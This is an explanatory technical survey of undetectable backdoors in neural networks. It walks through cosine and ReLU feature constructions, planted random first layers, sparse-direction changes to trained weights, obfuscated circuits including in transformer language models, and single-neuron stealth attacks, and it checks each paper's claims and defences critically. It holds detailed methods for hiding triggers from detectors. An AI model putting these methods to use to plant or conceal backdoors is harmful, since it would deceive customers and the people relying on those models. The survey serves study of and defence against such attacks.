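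The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. One can quickly turn any such formula into a network f and a function g that differ on at least one input exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast backdoor checker would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

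NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and a network built to encode a hard formula may have little in common with one that learned to classify photographs. Many large 3-SAT formulas that arise in practice are easy to solve. The result also does not give an attacker a way to produce hard cases together with their solutions, and an attacker who cannot find the trigger cannot use the backdoor. With an unforgeable signature scheme, the attacker can generate a new problem that is hard for everyone else, along with a secret key that makes it easy to solve.

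The proof's problem is also stricter than the one a customer faces. Requiring f to equal g everywhere would count every ordinary mistake as a backdoor, and a customer who already had a perfect labelling function would not need to buy a model. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues assume that their defender does not have even an accurate honest classifier.

*Attack of the Tails* also claims that a backdoor can occupy such a small region of the input space that methods that follow the slope of the network's output will almost never find it. The printed proof sketch uses the region where an input's n numbers average at least ½, but that region contains half of all inputs. Raising the threshold to ¾ repairs the calculation, because the region then contains at most a fraction e^(−n/8) of uniformly random inputs, or about 10^(−43) for inputs the size of an MNIST image. Outside the region the output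 is flat, so there is no slope to follow. However, a tester who submitted a completely white image would trigger this backdoor, and anyone who read the weights would see that it responds to brightness.

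## Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers used for training

A signature check can hide a backdoor from people who only submit inputs, but anyone who reads the weights can find it. An attacker who controls the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor from them too. For example, a provider could use the customer's data and program exactly as agreed and cheat only when drawing the network's random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a proof that the provider ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not protect the customer unless it also covered the random draws.

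Cryptography has a precedent in Dual EC DRBG, a NIST-standardised random number generator that turned out to have a backdoor. A customer can't check a network's random starting weights against the correct ones, because any set of numbers could have come up. The customer can only test whether the numbers look random, and an attacker can choose numbers that look random but still hide a backdoor.

### Cosine features and Learning With Errors

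The main construction of Goldwasser and colleagues targets a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features. It takes an input x of d numbers and computes m features of the form

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x means multiplying the entries of g and x in pairs and adding up the results. Each feature has its own list g of d random numbers from the bell curve and its own random shift b between 0 and 1. Training leaves these alone and only chooses a weight for each feature. The sign of the weighted sum gives the class.

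The attacker picks a secret list ω and draws every g so that g·ω lies extremely close to a half-integer, such as −2.5 or 7.5. In all other respects the lists follow the bell curve. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds ω to the input. This shifts every cosine by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, a feature with g·x + b = 0.1 has the value 0.81. If g·ω = 3.5, the trigger changes it to cos(2π · 3.6) = −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever the weights are, and the network gives the opposite class. The only exceptions are inputs with a weighted sum of almost exactly zero, which Goldwasser and colleagues exclude by assumption.

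The planted lists lie on thin parallel layers perpendicular to ω, so researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If ω has 100 nonzero entries, its length in this construction is 20 and the layers are 0.05 apart, while the distribution as a whole has a standard deviation of 1. Because the layers are so close together, the mean and variance along ω are practically the same as for honest lists. A search for directions of unusual variance, like the spectral-signature filter, therefore finds nothing. But someone who guessed ω could confirm the guess immediately, because practically all of the products g·ω would lie within 0.01 of a half-integer, compared with only about 2% for a wrong guess.

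Detecting the layers without knowing ω is a form of Learning With Errors, a problem behind much of the cryptography that is meant to withstand quantum computers. In its original form, someone chooses a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many equations about it. Each equation gives a random weighted sum of the secret numbers, keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, and adds a small random error. Without the errors, ordinary algebra recovers the secret. With them, nobody knows an efficient method. The continuous version uses lists y from the bell curve and publishes

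z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor, e is a small error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish such pairs (y, z) from pairs in which z is uniformly random between 0 and 1. Keeping only the lists y whose z is close to ½ produces the pancakes, with ω = γs.

Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a 2021 proof by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof shows that anyone who could solve the continuous problem efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve two long-studied problems about short vectors in lattices, even for the hardest lattices.

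A test for the backdoor would solve the pancake problem. Given a set of lists that are either all Gaussian or all pancakes, the tester could use them as the first layer of a network, train the final weights as usual, and run the test on the result. The network would have the backdoor if the lists were pancakes and not if they were Gaussian, so the test would reveal which kind they were. Seeing the random numbers used for training doesn't help the customer either, because those numbers are the same lists.

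The proof holds as d grows, so the choices it allows can still be weak at a particular d. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker spread ω over d^(1/c) of the d inputs, for any constant c. With d = 10,000, c = 2 gives a trigger that changes 100 inputs and has a length of 20. With c = 4, the trigger is less noticeable because it changes only 10 inputs and has a length of about 6.3. But its protection is also weaker, because the proof then depends on a lattice problem in 10 dimensions, which a computer can solve easily.

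### What the key is worth

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026) that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn found a weakness in the cosine network. Someone who doesn't know the secret key ω can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, so the key is of little use to an attacker.

The formula for the features suggests why. Adding a random list of length 1 to the input changes g·x by a different random amount for each feature, with a standard deviation of 1. The cosine repeats whenever g·x grows by 1, so this scrambles all the features. The weighted sum should then be about as likely to be positive as negative, and a few tries would usually flip the answer, whereas the key holder in the first example needs a change of length 20.

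Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their trigger is far smaller than natural adversarial perturbations, whose length they put at about √d. But the results they cite show that an input usually has a differently classified point within about that distance, and the nearest such point could be much closer. This does not affect the proof of undetectability. The key is still convenient for an attacker, because the same ω works on almost every input and using it requires no access to the model.

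The key would matter more in a network that otherwise resisted small changes to its input. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that if an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a network, no efficient procedure could certify that a network is robust. Such a procedure would have to accept the honest networks and reject the backdoored ones, so it would detect the backdoor. The cosine network does not seem robust enough for this argument to apply.

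### ReLU features and sparse PCA

In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to ReLU, a common neural network function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages m features of the form ReLU(g·x), where each g is again a fixed random list, and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. For inputs of length 1, the average is always close to 1/√(2π), or 0.40, so a useful threshold must lie near that value.

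The attacker chooses a secret direction ν of length 1 with only k nonzero entries. The lists g receive some extra spread along ν, so their variance in that direction is 1 + θ instead of 1. The trigger adds λν to the input, which makes g·x vary more from feature to feature. Because ReLU cuts off the negative values, more variation means a higher average. For inputs nearly perpendicular to ν, it becomes about

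√(1 + λ²(1 + θ)) / √(2π).

With θ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the average rises from 0.40 to 2.0, and the network outputs "yes". This backdoor cannot turn a "yes" into a "no".

Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a direction like ν, which has extra variance but few nonzero entries. A search for the direction of greatest variance fails if θ is below √(d/m), the threshold that also limits the spectral-signature filter. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that other efficient methods fail too, based on a link to the planted clique problem. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of points in a network of n points is linked, and a group of k points that are all linked to one another is then hidden in the network. When k is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to detect the group, and an efficient detector for sparse PCA would provide one. The argument therefore assumes that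 no efficient way exists. This assumption concerns typical random cases, so it is less well supported than one about the hardest lattices.

The printed claim allows θ to stay fixed while k grows more slowly than √d, which includes backdoors that are easy to find. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 10,000 features, θ = 0.5, and ν is spread evenly over five inputs. A defender can compute the average squared weight attached to each input. It is about 1.1 for those five inputs and about 1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The five are about seven standard deviations above the others, while the largest of 10,000 untampered values is usually only about four above the average. If ν is spread over 100 inputs, the difference is only a third of a standard deviation and this test fails. The attacker therefore has to change at least about √d inputs or use a smaller θ.

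The key gives little advantage here either. Without it, one can multiply an input of length 1 by five, which is also a change of length 4 and also raises the average to 2.0. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction, which they present to show that their approach is general.

van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis, built working versions of both constructions for image classification and reports that they did not affect accuracy. Both apply only to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that never change. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive it.

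### Deep networks with a random first layer

A tester with unlimited computing power could detect the cosine backdoor by trying every possible ω. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this weakness and extend the approach to networks with many layers, provided the model meets three conditions.

The first layer must multiply the input by a matrix A of independent random numbers drawn from the bell curve, and training must leave A unchanged. The layer turns n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Designers use such layers because they shrink the data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs.

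The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances too. If two points enter these layers a distance t apart, their outputs must be between αt and βt apart, for some fixed positive α and β. This rules out ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to zero, but allows "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies them by a small factor such as 0.01. It also rules out any later layer that reduces the number of values, so an ordinary classifier with ten outputs usually does not qualify. The condition suits embedding models, which turn each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures have similar lists.

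Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and draws every row of A so that its product with z is nearly zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the first layer gives nearly the same result for x and x + z. The later layers multiply the difference by at most β, and the final outputs also nearly coincide.

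This is hard to detect because honest matrices have such lists as well. In an honest matrix, the product of a row with a given z has a standard deviation of √n. It lies within κ√n of zero with a probability of about 0.8κ, for small κ. Call z a solution if this holds for all m rows. There are 2^n possible lists of signs, so an honest matrix has an average of

2^n · (0.8κ)^m

solutions, which is a large number as long as κ is somewhat larger than 2^(−n/m). The backdoored model therefore contains nothing that an honest model lacks. The attacker simply knows one of the solutions.

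The two distributions still differ slightly, because a matrix with many solutions can arise from many choices of z. Let N(A) be the number of solutions and E[N] its average over honest matrices. The attacker's procedure multiplies the honest probability density of each matrix by N(A)/E[N], so a matrix with twice the average number of solutions comes up twice as often. It follows that the total variation distance is

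½ · E | N(A)/E[N] − 1 |.

If N(A) typically differs from its average by 10%, the distance is 5%.

Most of the proof is devoted to showing that N(A) varies little. Bogdanov and colleagues find that

E[N²] / E[N]² ≤ 1 + O( (m/n) · log(n/m) + e^(−Ω(m)) ),

where O and Ω hide constant factors. The left side depends on how often two lists of signs are solutions of the same matrix. Lists that differ in only a few places tend to be solutions together, but such pairs are rare. Most of the variation comes from pairs that agree in about half their entries, which hardly affect each other but are extremely numerous. For large m, this bound makes the total variation distance at most of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

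### How strong the hidden backdoor is

To measure what the key is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output distance that any efficient algorithm without the key can achieve between two different inputs. The denominator is the largest output distance between x and x + z, over all inputs x. At a strength of 1 or less, the key gives no useful advantage. They prove that the strength is at least of order

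(α/β) · 2^(n/m) / √(nm),

apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m.

The proof assumes that Learning With Errors is hard, which implies that no efficient algorithm can take an honest matrix A and find a nonzero list of small whole numbers that A sends close to zero. Since the later layers cannot shrink distances by more than the factor α, two inputs with nearly equal outputs would provide such a list.

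This result applies to honest matrices, but the user of a backdoored model has a planted one. Even if the two distributions were within a total variation distance of 0.1, an algorithm could find z in one backdoored model out of ten and never succeed on an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out using the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of closeness that their bound on N also limits. If an algorithm succeeds with probability p on planted matrices, it succeeds with probability at least about p² on honest ones. An algorithm that succeeded on one planted matrix in ten would therefore succeed on at least about one honest matrix in a hundred, which would contradict the hardness assumption.

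Take m = 100 and n = 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, the entries of Az have the following sizes:

| How someone obtains z | Typical size of the entries of Az |
|---|---|
| Random signs | 100 |
| Best known efficient search | 10 |
| Planted by the attacker | 10^(−28) |

For these values, √(m/n) is 0.1. At that distance, the best possible test would be right 55% of the time. The logarithmic factor raises the distance to 0.21 and the best possible accuracy to 61%. The unknown constant factors could change both figures.

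Since 2^(n/m) = 2^100 is about 10^30 and √(nm) is 1,000, the guaranteed strength is around 10^27 if the later layers preserve distances exactly. With leaky ReLU at its usual setting of 0.01, each layer can reduce this by a factor of 100, so the guarantee falls to about 10^7 for ten layers and below 1 for fourteen. The actual backdoor may be much stronger, because the calculation assumes that every layer distorts distances as much as possible.

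Compressing the input more makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect. With m = 25, √(m/n) falls to 0.05 and 2^(n/m) rises to 2^400. But the model then gets 25 numbers instead of 10,000, and a customer may notice the loss of accuracy or refuse the design.

### A simple test that nearly reaches the limit

Bogdanov and colleagues also give a test that almost matches their bound. The tester adds up the squares of all the entries of A. In the example, an honest matrix gives a sum of 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,414. Planting z nearly eliminates each row's variation in one of the n directions, which lowers the average sum by 1 per row, to 999,900. A tester who flags every matrix with a sum below 999,950 is right 51.4% of the time.

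This advantage is tiny but always of order √(m/n), so nobody can improve the bound on the distance by more than the logarithmic factor. The test is also very fast, and its advantage shrinks too slowly for this construction to count as computationally undetectable, a standard the cosine network does meet.

The evidence also accumulates over several models. If a provider sold a thousand such models, each with its own z, a tester who added up all the sums could tell with about 87% accuracy whether the provider was honest.

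### Experiments

As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They added a multiple of z to make the change to the picture larger. They first had to make the pictures greyer to keep every pixel within the permitted range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. The embedding of an original ankle boot was then much closer to that of the altered boot than to that of another boot.

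The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size. The ratio n/m is only about 3, so 2^(n/m) is 8.4 and the guaranteed strength is far below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues report that they can make the altered and original pictures orders of magnitude closer than other pictures of the same type, depending on how undetectable the backdoor has to be. They leave the exact total variation distance for future work. The sum-of-squares test alone would be right about 58% of the time.

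Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a competitor to z in a single layer with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30. The best result from three search algorithms was 200 to 400 million times as far from zero as the planted solution. But Az was so close to zero in these tests that an honestly generated matrix would almost never have a comparable solution, so a tester with unlimited computing power could detect the planting nearly every time. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, but they have no proof. Their evidence includes a check that the numbers in each row follow a bell curve, but this is weak support because the check does not look for a hidden direction.

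An attacker can also make the backdoor too strong. LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, will recover z if Az is close enough to zero. In experiments with n up to 50 and m = 0.3n, LLL failed to recover z as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger matrices.

### Equal outputs for different inputs

This backdoor lets the attacker change an input a great deal without changing the output. Backdoors usually let the attacker choose a misclassification, but this one does not, so an attack success rate defined by a target output does not apply.

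If every pixel changes by only 1, a good model should give nearly the same output anyway. The harm comes from adding a large multiple of z, which covers the picture in visible noise but keeps the model's output close to its output for the original. Someone could use this to make an image-comparison system match a face with a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. Bogdanov and colleagues warn of false matches and missed matches in sensitive systems.

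They also suggest a benign use, in which a provider reveals z to prove that it trained a model, since nobody else could have found z. Anyone could check the claim with two queries, by comparing the model's outputs for z and for an input of all zeros. Revealing z would give everyone the backdoor, but the provider could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that it knows z without disclosing z.

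### Controlling the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to prevent the provider from hiding a backdoor in the random numbers. The customer can supply the numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can draw them together using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

Checking that the provider used the supplied random numbers takes little computation for the networks described here, because training never changes their first layer. The customer only has to compare that layer with the supplied numbers, a million of them when m = 100 and n = 10,000. In most networks, training changes all the weights, so the finished model no longer contains the starting values. For these networks, the customer would have to repeat the whole training, which defeats the purpose of outsourcing it, or ask for a proof that the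 provider ran it as declared.

Cryptographers have developed such proofs for computations in general. The provider does extra work while running the program so that the customer can check the result much faster than by rerunning the program. A provider who cheats will fail the check with high probability. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, but hoped the technology would improve.

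In practice, a customer would probably supply a short random seed and use a generator to expand it into millions of numbers. The customer must also specify the generator, because a provider who designed it could make it produce a planted matrix. Letting the provider choose among many public seeds is much less risky. If the provider chooses z in advance, an honest matrix of 100 by 10,000 numbers has the planted property with probability below 2^(−9,000), so trying seeds is hopeless. If the seed is fixed first, the provider can find a suitable z only by solving the hard problem that protects the backdoor from everyone else.

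A customer who supplies the random numbers could plant the backdoor themselves. This matters when other people depend on the model, such as loan applicants whose bank had it trained. Those people would have more reason to trust numbers from a public source or from several independent servers.

Even with perfect checks on the randomness and the training, a provider could still insert a backdoor. Training carried out correctly on poisoned data would pass, and so would a model whose weights the provider changed afterwards, unless the proof also covers the delivered weights. The checks also require an agreed procedure to compare with, but many customers pay a provider for its expertise and let it choose the data, the architecture and the training method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that case much harder and do not resolve it.

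## Hiding a backdoor in the weights of an already trained model

Training has adjusted every weight in most models that people download, so an attacker usually has no layer of untouched random numbers in which to hide a backdoor. Undetectability is also harder to prove, because a proof requires knowing the distribution of weights in networks without a backdoor. For trained networks, that distribution depends on the data, the architecture and the training program in a way that nobody knows how to write down.

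Researchers have avoided this problem in several ways, either by changing what counts as an honest model or by accepting a weaker kind of hiding.

### A noisy copy as the honest model

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, define the missing distribution of honest models. They start from an honestly trained image classifier f and add a little Gaussian noise to some of the weights in its final layers. They count these noisy copies as the honest models. A backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus extra variation along a secret direction with only k nonzero entries.

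The weights that feed one neuron form a column of d numbers. Subtract f's original weights and measure what remains in units of the noise. The altered columns of a noisy copy then have a variance of 1 in every direction, while those of a backdoored model have a variance of 1 + θ along the secret direction. Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem, which also protects the ReLU construction of Goldwasser and colleagues. Choudhary and colleagues assume that no efficient test succeeds if θ is much smaller than

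k · √(ln d / t),

where t is the number of altered columns.

As with the cosine network, the proof turns any detector into a solver for the underlying hard problem. Here it does so by adding the lists in question to f's weights. To cover several layers, it replaces one layer at a time. The guarantee holds even against a defender who knows f's original weights. But it is weaker than the cosine network's guarantee, because the proof shows only that the detector's advantage shrinks towards zero, not how fast.

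The noise is supposed to be too small to change f's outputs. If it is, the noisy copy is as free of backdoors as f, and a detector that evaluates models by their outputs must classify it as clean. If that detector cannot distinguish the noisy copy from the backdoored model, it must classify the backdoored model as clean too.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce these noisy copies. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that this does not matter, because a sound detector has to be right about every clean model, however it was produced. That is true of a universal detector, but a platform that screens uploaded models has an easier task. If honest suppliers never add such noise, the platform can reject noisy copies and backdoored models alike without turning away any honest supplier. The theorem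 does not show that this noise is hard to detect in trained weights.

The claim that noise leaves the answers unchanged also has limits. The proof covers only inputs that f classifies with a sufficient margin. The paper assumes that nearly all ordinary inputs meet this condition, but that assumption does not cover triggered inputs. In the experiments, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, and the trigger worked about equally often on both.

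### Where the experiments leave the theorem

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The table gives averages over ten runs. Its last column shows how often the trigger produced the target answer on the original model, which had no backdoor.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | Same trigger, original model |
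|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| House numbers, small network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
| House numbers, Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
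| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs, Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

The backdoor works, although its success on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points. The accuracy figures weaken the claim of undetectability. Noisy copies lost at most 0.24 points of accuracy, but the backdoored ResNets lost 7 to 9. The defender in this threat model has labelled images, and measuring accuracy on them is an efficient test that would by itself separate most of the backdoored ResNets from the noisy copies. The test would work much less well on the Vision Transformers, which lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

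This does not contradict the theorem, because the experiments used a much stronger signal than the theorem allows. The ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report imply that θ was between about 4,000 and 26,000. The theorem requires θ to be well below an expression that equals only about 15 to 17 for the layers they describe. In ResNet-18, they altered 10 columns of 512 weights. At that size, the spectral-signature filter's method, which searches for the direction of greatest variance, begins to work when θ is about √(512/10), or 7. A defender who had the original weights would therefore have found the secret direction easily.

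Choudhary and colleagues argue that their settings are compatible with the theorem because θ/k shows no systematic growth with d. But the theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing for a network with 512 weights per column and a signal this strong. A backdoor covered by the theorem would need a signal hundreds of times weaker, and Choudhary and colleagues do not report how often such a backdoor would succeed.

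The secret direction in the experiments was not random either, but came from a search for directions in which the network's own features respond strongly to a trigger. The defender has the same features and could run the same search. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the search gives a different result on each run and that sparse PCA is equally hard after a rotation, but nobody has measured how close the defender's result would be to the attacker's direction.

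They also tried three existing detectors, all of which look for a trigger that pushes many inputs into one class. Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger among changes to the image, FeatureRE among changes to the network's internal features, and UNICORN among both. Across all settings, Neural Cleanse flagged about a third of the backdoored models and a third of the noisy copies. FeatureRE gave the same result for both kinds of model in eight of the nine settings. UNICORN did somewhat better, flagging 28 of 90 backdoored models and 15 of 90 noisy copies. The backdoor therefore evades these detectors fairly well, but none of them looks for extra variance among the weights, which is the evidence the theorem is about.

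### Directions that training creates anyway

A network that can tell deer from horses must have some internal direction along which its representations of the two differ. Eggen and colleagues strengthen a sparse version of such a direction, so that a trigger can more easily make the network classify a picture of a deer as a horse. Their method uses no added noise or random secret, and each backdoor works for one source class and one target class.

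Eggen and colleagues' proof concerns an idealised layer whose weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. In that layer, the change to the weights produces the kind of distribution that appears in sparse PCA. But sparse PCA is hard only if the direction is unknown, and they accept that a defender could estimate theirs. In the idealised layer, the defender could then measure the variance along that direction. With 512 columns, the measurement varies by about 6% by chance, so an increase of 25% would stand out.

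Training makes a layer's weights vary much more in some directions than in others, so an unusually large variance could just as well come from ordinary training as from a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings no practical test can distinguish the two, even when the defender knows the direction and strength of the change to the weights. They have not proved this and cannot yet say how weak the change must be. They also assume that the defender cannot train models without a backdoor for comparison. A defender who could train a few dozen might learn what variance to expect along such a direction.

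Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the attack success rate ranged from 85% to 100%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by up to 9 percentage points in ResNet-18 and up to 3 in the Vision Transformer. They describe this drop as negligible, which fits the Vision Transformer better than ResNet-18.

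The trigger alone accounts for much of this success. The same triggers succeeded 53% of the time on average on models without the backdoor, compared with 93% on backdoored models. In four combinations, the model without the backdoor already gave the target answer at least 88% of the time, so changing the weights added only 4 to 11 percentage points. These triggers are adversarial examples, which the backdoor makes more reliable.

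The defences tested included removing little-used weights, limiting the size of the largest weights, and adding noise to all the weights. None was allowed to lower clean accuracy by more than 5%. The paper concludes that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations. But in two experiments, defences removed most of what the backdoor had added to the attack success rate. In one tissue experiment, limiting the weights reduced the rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% for the same trigger on an honest model. In one blood-cell experiment, either limiting the weights or adding noise reduced it from 90% to about 55%, compared with 49% on an honest model.

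### Scrambling honest and backdoored models alike

A supplier can make honest and backdoored models look the same by scrambling every model before delivery. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it is hard to read but still computes the same function. Indistinguishability obfuscation also guarantees that if two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can determine which of them an obfuscated program came from.

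A backdoored program does not compute the same function as an honest one, so this is not enough on its own to hide a backdoor. A standard cryptographic argument solves this problem with a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones.

1. Take an honest program and add a check that applies G to n bits of the input and compares the result with a stored string c. If they match, the program gives the attacker's answer.
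2. Suppose first that c is a random string of 2n bits. G can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings, so the chance that any input passes the check is at most 2^(−n). With n = 128, that is less than one in 10^38.
3. The check is then almost certainly dead, and the program computes the same function as the honest one. Once the honest program has been padded to equal length, obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
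4. Now replace the random c with G(key), where only the attacker knows the key. No efficient test can notice the replacement, because it would then distinguish G's output from random bits. The check now works for anyone who puts the key into the input.

Each step is undetectable, so the whole change from an honest program to a backdoored one is undetectable, even to a defender who can read every line. This simple version is replicable, because a triggered input contains the key and anyone who sees one can reuse it.

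Kalavasis and colleagues first convert a neural network into a Boolean circuit, a large arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, so that they can apply obfuscation to it. They then embed the backdoor in the circuit and convert the result back into a network, according to Eggen and colleagues' summary. The method requires no assumption about the distribution of trained weights, because obfuscation replaces the trained form of every model.

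The honest model therefore has to go through the obfuscator as well. An ordinary trained network would look nothing like an obfuscated one, and the proof doesn't cover that comparison. A supplier might justify obfuscation as protection for trade secrets, but a customer who insisted on an ordinary network would escape this attack. Obfuscation also limits what a defender can learn about a trigger condition. Choudhary and colleagues call indistinguishability obfuscation impractical, and Eggen and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this kind of backdoor on a real network.

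A less demanding aim is a backdoor that is unelicitable but not fully hidden. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues build one for language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They translate cryptographic functions into components of a transformer, the type of network on which most current language models are built, and place these among the model's weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, this protects the backdoor against every efficient adversary but falls short of full white-box undetectability.

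As with the plain signature check, a defender who reads the weights might find the combination's cryptographic component by its structure without learning what would activate it. The component might stand out because cryptographic calculations have to be exact, and there is no reason to expect weights designed for them to resemble the weights that training produces.

### Changing a single neuron

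Many customers check that a model still gives the expected outputs on a secret set of test inputs, but never inspect its weights. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) calculated how likely a change to one neuron is to pass such a check. Their attacker wants the model to give a chosen output on one trigger input, and knows the test set's approximate size but not its contents.

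Inside the network, each input becomes a list of n numbers, called its representation. The altered neuron activates only if an input's representation has a large enough component in the direction of the trigger's representation. In high dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a test input will rarely activate the neuron by chance.

Suppose that all the test representations lie within a distance R of the centre, and that an input can disturb the neuron only if it reaches at least a distance qR in the trigger's direction. If the trigger's representation lies exactly where the attacker planned, the probability that the change passes all M tests is at least about

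1 − M · (1 − q²)^((n−1)/2) / (q√(2πn)).

The fraction is a limit on the chance that any one test input gives the change away. Multiplying it by M covers the worst case, in which these chances never overlap. For q = 0.3, a value from the paper's experiments, the guaranteed probability of passing is:

| Dimension n | 2,500 tests | 100,000 tests | 1 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
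| 200 | 98% | 21% | no guarantee |
| 400 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.96% |

The number of tests is only a factor in the formula, but the dimension n is an exponent, so an owner can offset a modest increase in n only by running enormously more tests. "No guarantee" means that the formula gives a value below zero, in which case the attack may still succeed.

The attacker can also bring q closer to 1, which brings the guarantee closer to certainty for any fixed n and M. This is the inevitability in the paper's title. The guarantee depends on the attacker finding an input with the required representation, and Tyukin and colleagues assume that this search succeeds.

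Small errors in that search quickly weaken the guarantee, so the paper also derives a bound for test inputs drawn at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated in any one place. The table compares the two bounds for 2,500 tests with n = 200. The error is the distance between the trigger's representation and its planned position, divided by the planned position's distance from the centre.

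| Error | Any test set | Randomly drawn test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | no guarantee | 88.6% |
| 20% | no guarantee | 14.8% |
| 30% | no guarantee | 0.04% |

If the attacker can vary the representation in only five of the 200 dimensions, the bound for any test set gives no guarantee, but the bound for random test sets still guarantees between 33% and 67% over the same range of errors.

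Tyukin and colleagues say their bounds could be conservative, and their experiments suggest they are. In one, they added a neuron to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and checked it against 1,000 secret images. Each image's representation had 128 numbers, of which only about nine were nonzero on average. With n = 9 and the experiment's q of 0.45, the first formula gives each test image up to a 12% chance of exposing the change, which is too high to guarantee anything across 1,000 images. Yet 13 of 20 attacks left the network's output unchanged on all of them. With n = 128, the same formula would make success near-certain, so the number of dimensions the network actually uses matters more than the width of its layers.

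On handwritten digits, with a test set of about 2,500 images, all 20 attacks that added a neuron passed, as did 17 of the 20 that replaced an existing one. Restricting the attacks to fewer dimensions lowered these numbers to 10 and 8. Doubling the distance of the trigger's representation restored them to 20 and 17, as expected from the bounds.

Replacing a neuron works because large networks contain redundant neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, Tyukin and colleagues could remove any one of 85 of the 128 neurons in a late layer without changing any answer on the secret test set. They recommend trimming such neurons and using narrower layers, which would leave an attacker fewer neurons to replace.

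These guarantees cover a single trigger input, whereas most backdoors respond to a whole class of inputs. They also protect the attacker only from tests of the model's answers.

### Comparing with the original weights

A customer who has a copy of the model from before the attack can find the change by comparing the two files. Even if altering a single neuron doesn't affect performance on the secret test set, it changes the weights. Tyukin and colleagues suggest keeping a hash of the network, a short code computed from its contents that will almost certainly change if the network does. The customer can then detect tampering without storing a second copy, provided the first download came from a safe source.

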